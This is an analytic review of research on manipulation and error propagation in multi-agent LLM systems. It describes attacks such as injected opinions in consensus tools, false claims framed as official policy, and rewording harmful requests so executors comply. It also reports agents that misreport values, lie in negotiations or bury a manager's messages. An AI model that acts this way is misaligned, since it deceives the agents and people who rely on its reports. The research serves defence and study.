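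Wolf and colleagues explain that the dishonest agents in the second layer had read three truthful answers and repeated some of the truth in their own. When the researchers made them ignore the earlier answers, the second layer became the more damaging position. This suggests that a reviser that has to keep the original facts is less able to mislead than an agent that writes freely, because it also passes on material that supports the original conclusion. Agent A had this problem too, since a careful reader could have used B's surviving caveat to question the recommendation.

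The first-layer result is more worrying for anyone who relies on honest revisers. The three second-layer agents were honest, had the passage and knew the correct answer, yet they passed on enough of the opposers' arguments to leave the aggregator at 23.2%, far below the 46.2% it scored with no help. An honest agent that carefully considers everything it reads can apparently repeat a false argument and become a second source for it.

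Another comparison separates the harm done by a dishonest agent's text from the harm of losing an honest contribution. In the version with the divided passage, the researchers removed the dishonest agent's text before the aggregator read the rest. The group thereby lost that agent's part of the passage, yet accuracy rose in every case. The gain ranged from 15 percentage points, for a promoter with the Llama aggregator, to 45, for an opposer with Mixtral. The aggregator was better off with a gap in its information than with a misleading text filling it. (The same reasoning led the researchers to test several ways of filtering out suspicious answers, which a later section covers.)

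### Do newer models resist better?

All the models in these tests date from 2024, and the newer evidence is encouraging but not directly comparable. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports tests with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025, in which one of three agents deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 10 percentage points, depending on how the agents communicated. It fell least with the paper's own method, which learns whom each agent should listen to. The percentages are consistent with a test of 70 questions, in which case only five questions would separate the best and worst methods, so the ranking of the methods is not very secure.

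The low rates that Liu and colleagues found with GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest the same thing. But in both of these newer studies, the agents could work out the answer themselves or look up evidence. Wolf and colleagues' aggregator could do neither, since it knew the passage only through other agents' arguments. A stronger model should be better at spotting an argument that contradicts itself, but it can't compare a summary with a document it doesn't have. So I expect stronger models to help less in systems that hide the original document.

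A larger aggregator helped less on open-ended requests, where there is no correct option to find. In Wolf and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval, larger aggregators wrote better answers, but one dishonest agent lowered their scores about as much as it lowered those of smaller ones. Switching one second-layer agent from honest to deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points when that agent was Llama 3.1 405B, 7.0 points when it was the 8B version and 4.5 points when it was Mixtral 8x22B. The harm did not rise steadily with the dishonest agent's ability, but the strongest model did the most. Newer models will be better at deceiving other agents as well as at reading their answers.

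### Replacing one participant's opinion

The dishonest agents in these layered systems wrote their own texts. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) came closer to rewriting by replacing one person's opinion with a different text and leaving the others unchanged. Participants in the British experiment behind the Habermas Machine had written the original opinions.

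The January 2026 version of the study tests 62 policy questions, with three to six opinions in each group. A model first wrote a consensus statement from the untouched opinions. The researchers then overwrote one opinion with an attacking text, and the model wrote a new statement. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the original statement matched the majority view of the participants, which left 35,521 pairs. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs whose label went from $i$ to $j$, the attack success rate is

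$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}},$$

or simply the share of pairs in which the label changed.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was between 26% and 39% for most groups of topics. Across Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, commands and claims that agreement was impossible succeeded 35% to 52% of the time, while emotional appeals and invented statistics succeeded 25% to 32% of the time. All three models are small, and the system that wrote the original British statements used a much larger one.

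The researchers also matched the questions to the manifestos of British and Northern Irish parties to see whose positions the changes would have favoured. No party took part in the discussions. The success rate ranged from about 41% to nearly 80% for unionist and socially conservative parties, and was generally below 27% for the others. The gap suggests that the statements moved more easily in some political directions than in others, which an average over all the pairs would hide.

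### What counts as a successful attack

Overwriting an opinion both adds an attacking text and removes an honest one. Suppose three participants support a policy and two oppose it. If the attacker replaces a supporter's opinion with one against the policy, the group now appears to oppose it by three to two. A faithful summariser should report the new majority, and its statement would count as a successful attack under the study's criteria. Just deleting the supporter's opinion would leave a tie, and a statement that accurately reported the tie would count too. Gudiño and colleagues observe that the models were especially vulnerable when the two sides were evenly balanced.

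In the voting illustration, deleting one of five honest answers and settling ties with a coin flip lowers the majority's accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%, while replacing that answer with a wrong one lowers it to 65.2%. The missing answer alone therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss. This is only a rough guide to consensus statements, where the share could be quite different. A version of the experiment that only deleted the opinion would measure it.

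The success rate also includes changes the attacker did not want, such as a statement that goes from supporting a policy to being ambiguous, or one that moves in the opposite direction to the attack. The researchers acknowledge that small disturbances easily flip uncertain cases, and that including the ambiguous label makes the rates much higher. This scoring particularly favours attacks that claim agreement is impossible. A consensus statement that repeats the claim will probably look ambiguous, so the attack can count as a success without winning support for any position.

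The comparison between types of text is of limited use because the emotional appeals are also injections. The appeals in the study's appendix refer to children and suffering, but they also urge the model to prioritise the attacker's position in the consensus statement. Their success rate is therefore little evidence of what emotional framing would do by itself. A detector for injected commands, used as part of a defence covered in a later section, flagged nearly all the attacking texts and none of the honest opinions.

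A larger replication used 26,502 statements by candidates in Swiss parliamentary elections, with each consensus statement based on 5 to 40 opinions. Success rates stayed above zero even with more than 30 contributors. A rate above zero is weak evidence that the attack worked when any change of label counts as a success, because a model's statements can vary a little for unrelated reasons.

The study is good evidence that one text among a handful can change a small model's report of the group's view, at least when that text contains instructions on what to write. Its evidence about a reviser that only changes emphasis is indirect.

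### When an agent edits a peer's work

Very few experiments have an agent edit a peer's draft while keeping the facts and leaving the peer's name on the result. Researchers usually define the attacker in a way that rules this out. In *GroupGuard* (2026), for instance, dishonest agents can mislead the group through their own messages but cannot alter the record of the discussion. This assumption is reasonable for a debate in which a program copies every message word for word, but it doesn't fit a system in which the developer has assigned one agent to revise what another wrote.

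A direct test would need four versions of the same discussion: one with B's original answer, one without it, one where A makes its case under its own name, and one where the same case appears as B's answer. The difference between the last two would show how much attributing the case to B adds, which none of the experiments above can measure.

The closest existing case is a chain of agents in which each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies such systems. Each agent passes on the user's task, a list of everything completed so far and a description of what remains. A dishonest agent in this study cannot forge a message from another agent, but it can change, drop or add entries describing what earlier agents did, because the list of completed work travels inside its own message.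 It can also rewrite the user's task, so that every later agent works on the wrong problem.

Such edits help the attacker avoid blame, since an honest agent further down the chain may write the wrong final answer in good faith. Laws and colleagues tested two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, and report that a single dishonest agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail. That is the worst result across a range of attacks, including giving the user a wrong answer directly, so it is not an estimate of the harm from editing the record. The edits could also falsify the record outright, a cruder method than framing.

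*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that altered information to its own advantage. It knew the true values of a set of targets and reported them to a second agent, which chose its targets from the report and had no other way to learn the values. The reward depended on both the joint result and each agent's own gains. The first agent often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, so the second agent chose the overvalued targets and left the better ones for the first agent in the next round. The first agent gave false numbers rather than framing true ones misleadingly, and it was relaying data rather than revising a peer's draft. But a reviser with a stake in the outcome is in much the same position whenever its readers can't see the original.

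An outsider who tampers with messages in transit could have a similar effect without controlling any agent. *MESA* (2026) replaces the messages on one link at a time with incorrect content and compares the consequences.

Even without an attacker, agents tend to act on a restatement as though it were the original. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined agents working on long tasks, where a model periodically condenses the agent's history into a summary. The agent then cannot tell which entries record something that happened and which the summariser inferred. The researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Because they looked only at failures, this does not show how often summaries mislead agents. But an agent that acts on an accidental error in a summary has no obvious way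 to resist a deliberate one. The developers of the Hermes agent place a notice above every summary telling the agent to treat it as background and not as instructions. The notice may stop the agent from obeying the summary, but it doesn't help the agent tell which entries are true.

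## Slanted rewriting that nobody planned

Agent A could have revised the answer about text-extraction systems this way without intending to promote any option. Restating a text loses details, and most of the lost details may have counted against one option. The agent's model may also favour one answer regardless of what other agents report, or the agent's role may reward one answer. Whether or not the result counts as manipulation, a developer could address the first cause by keeping a better record of the facts, the second by using another model, and the third by changing the role.

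### Facts that disappear in discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through a discussion. They took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit that had divided human readers, and 1,044 news articles, and paired each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each text into short, checkable statements, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for an article. It then marked about eight statements per text as critical, meaning that omitting any one of them could change how someone understood or answered the question.

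GPT-5 also sorted the facts into four partial accounts. Each agent received one account and an assigned answer, and wrote a post that had to mention all its facts. For three rounds the agents read each other's posts and rewrote their own, with instructions to keep their facts as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still expressed. If $F$ is the full set of facts and $F_i^{(j)}$ the set in agent $i$'s post after round $j$, the share that survives somewhere in the group is

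$$\frac{\left|\bigcup_i F_i^{(j)}\right|}{|F|}.$$

When agents running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, discussed news and all read each other's posts, the share of critical facts they preserved fell to 65.9% after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three. When the agents rewrote their own posts three times without reading anyone else's, the share fell by only 19.2 percentage points. Repeated rewriting therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss, and responding to peers accounts for the rest.

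Two smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash, kept more in the same setting (64.8% and 71.5%). GPT-4.1 also wrote the shortest summaries of news articles, averaging 87 words against 146 and 133 for the other two, so its brevity probably explains some of the gap.

Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, but those figures overstate the loss because an agent's score falls when it picks up a peer's fact as well as when it drops one of its own. In one example, the agents discussed whether a woman would be wrong to let her boyfriend miss their holiday because he hadn't renewed his passport. One agent started with six facts and ended with two of them plus one it had learned. It had kept a third of its own facts, but it scored 28.6%.

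If facts disappeared at random, the group would know less but would not lean either way on average. The losses were not quite random, because the surviving facts were more general than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction compared with 2.33. For the dilemmas, GPT-5 judged that the facts surviving anywhere in the group would seriously mislead a reader in 31.0% of cases after one round and 64.5% after three. People checked GPT-5's choice of critical facts but not this judgement, which also doesn't show which answer the surviving facts favoured.

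The group's answers also got worse, though it is unclear how much lost facts contributed. The group wrongly answered 19.2% of the easy dilemmas that a single model had answered correctly with the full text. But its agents had started with partial accounts and assigned answers, which could have caused some of those errors even if no facts had been lost. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts.

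### A model's own leanings

Agents built on the same model share its habits. On the platform that Low and colleagues studied, many opinions began with the same phrase, which is easy to notice. A shared preference for one answer would be much harder to notice, and combining the agents' views would not cancel it out.

Wan and colleagues looked for such preferences by asking each model the question directly and comparing its answer with the majority view after the discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and whose messages each agent could read. The researchers conclude that discussion often pulls a group towards the answer its model already favoured.

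The 59% match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model had read the full background before it answered, so its answer and the group's may have matched because the facts supported both. Two unrelated yes-or-no answers would also match about half the time if both were evenly split, so 59% is unimpressive. A better test would give the same facts and starting positions to groups built on different models and see whether their conclusions differed.

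If shared leanings are the problem, mixing models could help. In the news discussions, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. But the mixed group's models kept an average of 56.2% when each discussed only with copies of itself, so the group may have done well mainly because two of its members were good at keeping facts.

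### How a small error becomes agreement

A restatement can also introduce an error, which other agents then repeat. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ states a false claim, or relies on it, in round $t$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that one message passes the claim on, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 when agent $i$ reads agent $j$ and 0 otherwise, then

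$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that newly adopt it, and the product is the chance that none of the messages an agent reads passes the claim on. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the table of $a_{ij}$ values, measures how densely the agents are connected.

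Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.3. If five agents all read each other, $\rho(A)$ is 4 and the claim spreads, because $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.4, which exceeds $\delta$. If four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, $\rho(A)$ is 2 and the claim dies out. The rule is less useful for a one-way chain, where $\rho(A)$ is zero, because it never predicts growth even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

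Xie and colleagues imitated an accidental error by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six popular multi-agent frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

In two frameworks where a central agent directs several workers, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, but an error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Aggregators and summarisers are often in that central position, so their unintentional errors are likely to spread furthest.

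But agents have good reason to trust their own instructions, so this set-up probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake would spread. A later experiment in the same study is more informative, although it tests a deliberate attack. A bare false claim inserted into an ordinary message reached the final product in at most 11.7% of tasks in 17 of the 18 combinations of framework and task type, and in 46.7% of tasks in the other. When the researchers presented the claim as official policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of tasks in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 31.7% to 51.7%.

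Groups ignored most errors that were stated plainly but accepted most that sounded official. A careless summariser could accidentally make an error sound official, for instance by changing "one document mentions a new source" to "the confirmed source is".

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. This is plausible, but their measurement does little to support it. They counted the rounds of erroneous material that had built up before a correction, and found 1.0 for an early correction and 3.9 for a late one. That count will almost always be higher when the correction comes later, and it does not show whether the late correction worked.

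### When rewording changes the next agent's task

An intermediate agent can change how the next agent responds without adding a false claim. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, using a system in which a planner turns a request into steps and an executor carries them out. They wrote 30 harmful requests in two versions each, one openly harmful and one worded as routine work. They call this rewording operational reframing. Because they did it themselves, the results don't show how often a planner would disguise a request unprompted.

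They compared five routes to the executor. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as executor and Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, the executor complied at these rates:

| What the executor received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The open request | 43.3% |
| The reworded request | 64.4% |
| The planner's version of the reworded request, as an ordinary message | 41.1% |
| The planner's version of the open request, presented as approved | 31.1% |
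| The planner's version of the reworded request, presented as approved | 43.3% |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that neither the rewording nor the planner made any difference. The intermediate steps show that the total is zero because large effects cancelled out:

$$+21.1 - 23.3 + 2.2 = 0.$$

Rewording raised compliance by 21.1 percentage points, passing the request through the planner lowered it by 23.3, and the note of approval added 2.2.

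The rewording worked because it made a plainly harmful request look like an ordinary job, so the executor had to work out the harm for itself instead of only deciding whether to help with it. A planner can obscure the harm further by passing on only a list of steps, which may not reveal their purpose. If the planner adds a note that it has approved the steps, the executor may also assume that someone else has already considered the risks.

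Because the zero came from opposing effects cancelling out, it could easily disappear if a developer changed one component. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, the Claude planner raised compliance by 4 points, while a Gemini planner raised it by 34.

Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect on GPT-4o-mini to the planner's refusals. In a separate analysis of the open requests, the executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner had refused and 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. But the 23.3-point drop occurred with the reworded requests, and the planner refused only 8.9% of those, so refusals can explain at most 8.9 points of the drop. The rest may have come from how the planner rewrote the requests, or from chance. The 78.6% figure is also hard to interpret, because the planner had probably already refused the most blatant requests.

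None of these separate effects was statistically reliable with 30 requests. A larger set of 114 requests gave firmer results for the rewording, which raised compliance by 16.1 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 23.7 points for DeepSeek-Chat, and hardly at all for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the size of the effect depends on who judges compliance. GPT-4o-mini's increase disappeared when Claude Haiku judged a smaller sample.

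The same cancellation could occur with slanted answers, although they differ from harmful orders. A reviser that makes every answer sound more decisive might pass its output to an aggregator that makes it sound more cautious. The final text would look balanced until someone replaced one of the two agents.

### When the role rewards one answer

An agent's role can give it a reason to slant information even if no one asks it to. The agent described earlier misreported the values of targets because its reward depended partly on its own gains. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests how six models respond to such incentives. It defines manipulation as distorting, withholding or arranging information in ways that undermine someone's informed decision, and makes no claim about what the models intend.

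The six environments were a negotiation, a debate, a game about contributing to a common fund, a sales conversation, a committee choosing a candidate, and the sorting of a manager's inbox. In each one, the researchers tested every combination of five instructions (ranging from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission), three levels of incentive, and three levels of difficulty (how much the agent needed manipulation to succeed). This gave 45 conditions per environment, and the researchers completed 13,590 runs in total.

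In the negotiation, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. The researchers counted a lie when an agent overstated its true value by more than 10%. Zaman and colleagues give these lie rates on a conference poster:

| Model | Lying forbidden | No instruction | "Maximise your payoff" | Lying permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
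| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 57% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 3% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 44% | 47% |

For four of the models, a plain instruction to maximise the payoff produced about as much lying as permission to lie. A developer who writes such an instruction may not realise what it invites. (The model names need some caution, since the paper's technical appendix lists the models actually called as "gpt-5" for GPT-5.5 and "deepseek-v3.2" for DeepSeek V4 Pro.)

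The inbox test is closer to a summariser's work, because the agent decides what someone else sees. The agent's instructions suggested that the company would prefer the manager not to spend time on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers measured how much more often the agent buried important messages on that topic than other important messages. Under a ban, the gap was 19.8 percentage points for Llama and below 6 for the other models. With permission, it rose to 72 points for Llama and 25 for DeepSeek, but stayed at about zero for Claude and GPT-5.5.

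A ban helps less when the role requires a slant. An agent assigned the false side of a debate still has to argue for it, so the ban made its case milder but not honest. In the sales test, though, a ban kept the number of misleading answers low. Across all the instructions in that test, the product mattered most, because an honest answer about a serious defect would lose the sale.

Zaman and colleagues' results give mixed support to another of their claims, that telling an agent how its performance will be judged has little effect unless the task's actual payoffs change. On their scale of sensitivity to incentives, a real penalty for lying in the negotiation scored 0.250. Incentives that were only stated in the prompt scored 0.079 or less in four environments, but 0.181 in the committee. The inbox average was 0.079, but Gemini scored 0.203 and Grok 0.187, while the other four models scored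 0.042 or below.

### Why one test cannot certify a model

If some models were generally more manipulative than others, they should rank in a similar order on every task. Zaman and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two tasks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Across the ten pairs formed by the first five environments, with manipulation permitted, the average was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales conversation.

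The average correlation probably understates how consistent the models are. In the debate, the researchers counted how often an agent shifted the jurors' beliefs, which depends on its skill at persuasion as well as its willingness to mislead. Without the debate, the average rises to 0.26. Also, with only six models, the correlation between any two tasks would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results could miss a moderate general tendency to manipulate.

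Individual results make a more convincing case against relying on a single test, because a model's behaviour in one test can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. When the researchers forbade lying, Llama told no lies in 180 negotiations. If those runs were independent, its true lie rate under those conditions is unlikely to exceed 1.7%. Yet under a similar ban in the inbox test, it buried a substantial share of the messages. GPT-5.5 did the reverse. It lied in 59% of cases when the negotiation rules permitted lying, but suppressed nothing when allowed to hide messages.

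A clean result also applies only to the instructions and stakes that were tested. GPT-5.5's lie rate in the negotiation rose from zero to 41% when the researchers removed the ban. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, though the study did not measure this. None of its six environments required an agent to restate a peer's answer, so a developer who wants to know whether a model would revise honestly still has to test it on that task.

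## Why the receiving agent takes over the slant

A slanted answer does no harm until another agent acts on it. Suppose a third agent, C, has studied the trial of the two text-extraction systems and decided that the company should wait. It then reads Agent A's revision and switches to "adopt". C may have switched because the revision contained an argument it had missed, because the tone was confident, or because two other agents now seem to favour adoption. It may also have been unsure all along, and would have changed its answer if asked to think again.

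The transcript looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An agent that follows good arguments needs no fixing. Hiding how many agents are on each side might help an agent that follows the majority, but not one that changes its answer whenever anyone asks twice.

Researchers can separate these reasons by repeating the exchange with one thing changed. Asking C to reconsider without showing it anything new measures how often it changes its answer anyway. Showing C the others' answers without their arguments measures its tendency to agree with them, provided that another version presents the same answer without attributing it to anyone. Adding the arguments shows what they contribute, but only comparing good arguments with bad ones can show whether the better ones persuade C more. To measure the effect of authority or tone, researchers keep the argument fixed and change only how its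 author is described or how confidently it is worded.

### Persuasive adversaries in debate

The early experiments had few of these controls. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates among three agents, one of which, the adversary, was told to defend a wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They measured how the accuracy of the majority vote changed between the first and last rounds, and how many of the other agents came to agree with the adversary. The adversary voted for the wrong answer in every round, so its vote cannot explain a fall in accuracy between rounds.

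With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on the subject, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. With GPT-4o, accuracy changed by only −6 to +9 points, and agreement with the adversary fell in all four subjects. Both models are now old, but the contrast was an early sign that a debate's vulnerability might depend more on the agents hearing the arguments than on the debate format.

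Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found damage on a similar scale in *When collaboration fails*, published in *Scientific Reports*. One adversarial agent that argued coherently and confidently lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. Retrieved documents, even poor ones, could make the adversary's flawed arguments seem more credible.

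As described earlier, the trained insider that Ju and colleagues placed among three honest agents did even more damage. The researchers also tested an insider in a game where three honest agents, each at a position between 0 and 20, try to meet at one position within ten rounds. The insider cut their success rate from 46% to 14%. No position in this game is more correct than any other, so an agent can do damage without arguing for anything false.

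None of these results shows why the honest agents changed their answers. Ju and colleagues' training rewarded whatever changed the listeners' answers, whether that was a plausible argument or a confident tone. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could also fall over the course of a debate when no agent was trying to mislead, even if stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

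### Answers that would have changed anyway

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured instability directly. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered its original answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

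This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. The copies changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the other answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Someone who ran only the last version might conclude that peers had changed half the answers, even though most of those changes would have happened without peers.

Hao and colleagues sorted the cases by the least exposure that produced a change, and checked whether each change helped:

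| When the agent changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last two rows count only switches to an answer that a peer had given. The middle row, which the researchers call strict conformity, covers 29.3% of the agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone.

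Repeating the question only once probably misses some agents whose answers are unstable. In a separate test on difficult science questions, three identical requests to the same model produced different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Some of the 960 conformists may therefore have switched to a peer's answer by chance.

How often answers change also depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request, so a baseline from one experiment is of little use in another. When reconsidering, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On the science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

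The same control weakens the case for debate. In Hao and colleagues' test, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise found that agents gained as much accuracy by revising their work without communicating as they did by debating.

### A wrong answer with no speaker

Experiments on conformity usually show an agent the same wrong answer from several peers, which combines a group of speakers with a repeated statement. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speakers. They tested six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, read a short block of inserted text, and answered again. The inserted wrong answer was normally the one the model had found most plausible.

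| What the model read before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

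Attributing the answer to numbered people made it slightly less persuasive than leaving it unattributed. Attributing it to an expert panel added 12.9 percentage points over the unattributed version, but only 2.1 in a test without multiple-choice options. A researcher who tested only the panel could have mistaken most of the effect for deference to experts.

Part of the 66.5% may come from confusion. When the six unattributed lines stated the *right* answer, the models still changed 25.7% of their right answers to wrong ones. They can't have been following the text, so the repeated lines must have disrupted them in some other way. The difference between the two rates, about 41 points, is a rough estimate of the effect of the wrong answer itself, and it is still much larger than anything the speakers added.

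Whether the text looks like evidence seems to matter more. In a separate test of two models, wrong answers replaced right ones 97.0% of the time when the lines had no label and 98.9% when a label called them a retrieved reference. When the label called them an unrelated random string, the rate fell to 52.0%, which is still high for text that the prompt describes as meaningless.

The number of speakers did have some effect. In another test of the same two models, one named speaker changed 51.3% of right answers and six changed 62.7%. But a single unattributed line changed 91.6%, so stating a slanted recommendation may be enough for A to sway the receiving agent, even without the appearance of a second supporter.

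Hao and colleagues saw a much stronger effect of numbers with GPT-4o. They varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that could recognise the right answer should have gained more from the lone correct peer, but most of the gain came when a second correct peer ended the wrong answer's majority.

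### Authority, authorship and tone

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, kept a peer's message fixed and changed only the description of its author. They measured the effect as

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $X$ is the agent's previous answer and $Y$ is the peer's. An increase of one in $m$ multiplies the odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own by about 2.7. The three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) are small, which allowed the researchers to read these probabilities directly.

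Describing the peer as a tenured professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by about 1.1 for Qwen, 1.0 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma. Giving it a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied them by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 respectively. All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. Valuing reliability above rank is reasonable, but the agent's only evidence for either is the text itself.

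The agent's own name is the label most directly relevant to whether it revises its answer. Batra and colleagues swapped the contents of two messages, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous answer. This multiplied the odds that the agent would favour the text by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

As suggested earlier, Agent B could object if it saw A's revision under B's name. These results make that protection look weaker, because B might take the revision as its own view and defend it. However, the experiment used a peer's complete answer, not a slanted version of the agent's own writing. B's surviving caveat could make the change easier to notice or the revision more convincing.

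How a message arrives can also affect its authority. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave agents the same false report in two ways. The agents adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. An aggregator may therefore question a reviser's text less when it receives the text as finished work than when it receives the same text in a debate.

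The effect of tone is harder to isolate because confident writers usually also make different arguments. In Hu and Qu's test, the named peers sounded slightly less certain than the numbered people but were more persuasive. The names and the conversational style changed together, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of confidence. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that Qwen3's answers would look convincing to a non-expert even when wrong, but it doesn't test whether the other model changed its answers for that reason.

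### Good reasons and bad ones

A peer's reasons do matter. Batra and colleagues showed agents either the peers' final answers alone or their reasoning without the final answer. For Qwen, the answers raised $m$ by 0.59 and the reasoning raised it by 1.31. The reasoning therefore accounted for

$$\frac{1.31}{0.59 + 1.31} \approx 69\%$$

of the combined effect. The figure for Gemma was 60%. In debates where agents explain themselves, then, most of a message's influence comes from its explanation.

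Hao and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o agents were no better at following good explanations than bad ones. They compared agents that were initially wrong and had a correct peer with agents that were initially right. After adjusting for how many peers initially agreed with each agent, they found that 33.1% of the wrong agents adopted a correct answer when they saw only their peers' answers, and 40.4% did when they also saw the reasoning. Among the agents that were initially right, the share that adopted a wrong answer rose from 24.4% to 32.1% when they saw the reasoning too.

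Seeing reasons increased helpful changes of answer by 7.3 points and harmful ones by 7.7, so the agents became easier to persuade but no better at judging which answers were right. They still moved towards right answers more often than wrong ones, but by about the same margin as before they saw any reasons.

This result is discouraging when an answer is slanted. A's revision contains a reason ("the new system halved failures") that is true and relevant but does not settle the question. An agent that gives weight to reasons without checking how strongly they support the conclusion would find it quite persuasive.

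### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that agree with each other at the expense of their task. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to end a disagreement, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished answer without assessing it.

Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, starts with debates in which the agents disagree and at least one is right:

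$$\text{DCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of these debates that end with every agent right}}{\text{number of these debates}}.$$

The rate was 86.4% for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B that debated common-sense questions directly, and 49.4% for three copies. Neither group answered more accurately than a single copy.

The measure behind these figures also counts debates that end in continued disagreement, so they are weaker evidence of sycophancy than they seem. Two agents that never changed their minds would score 100%, although neither would be sycophantic. Some of the improvement with three agents may also occur because a correct answer can then start with a majority.

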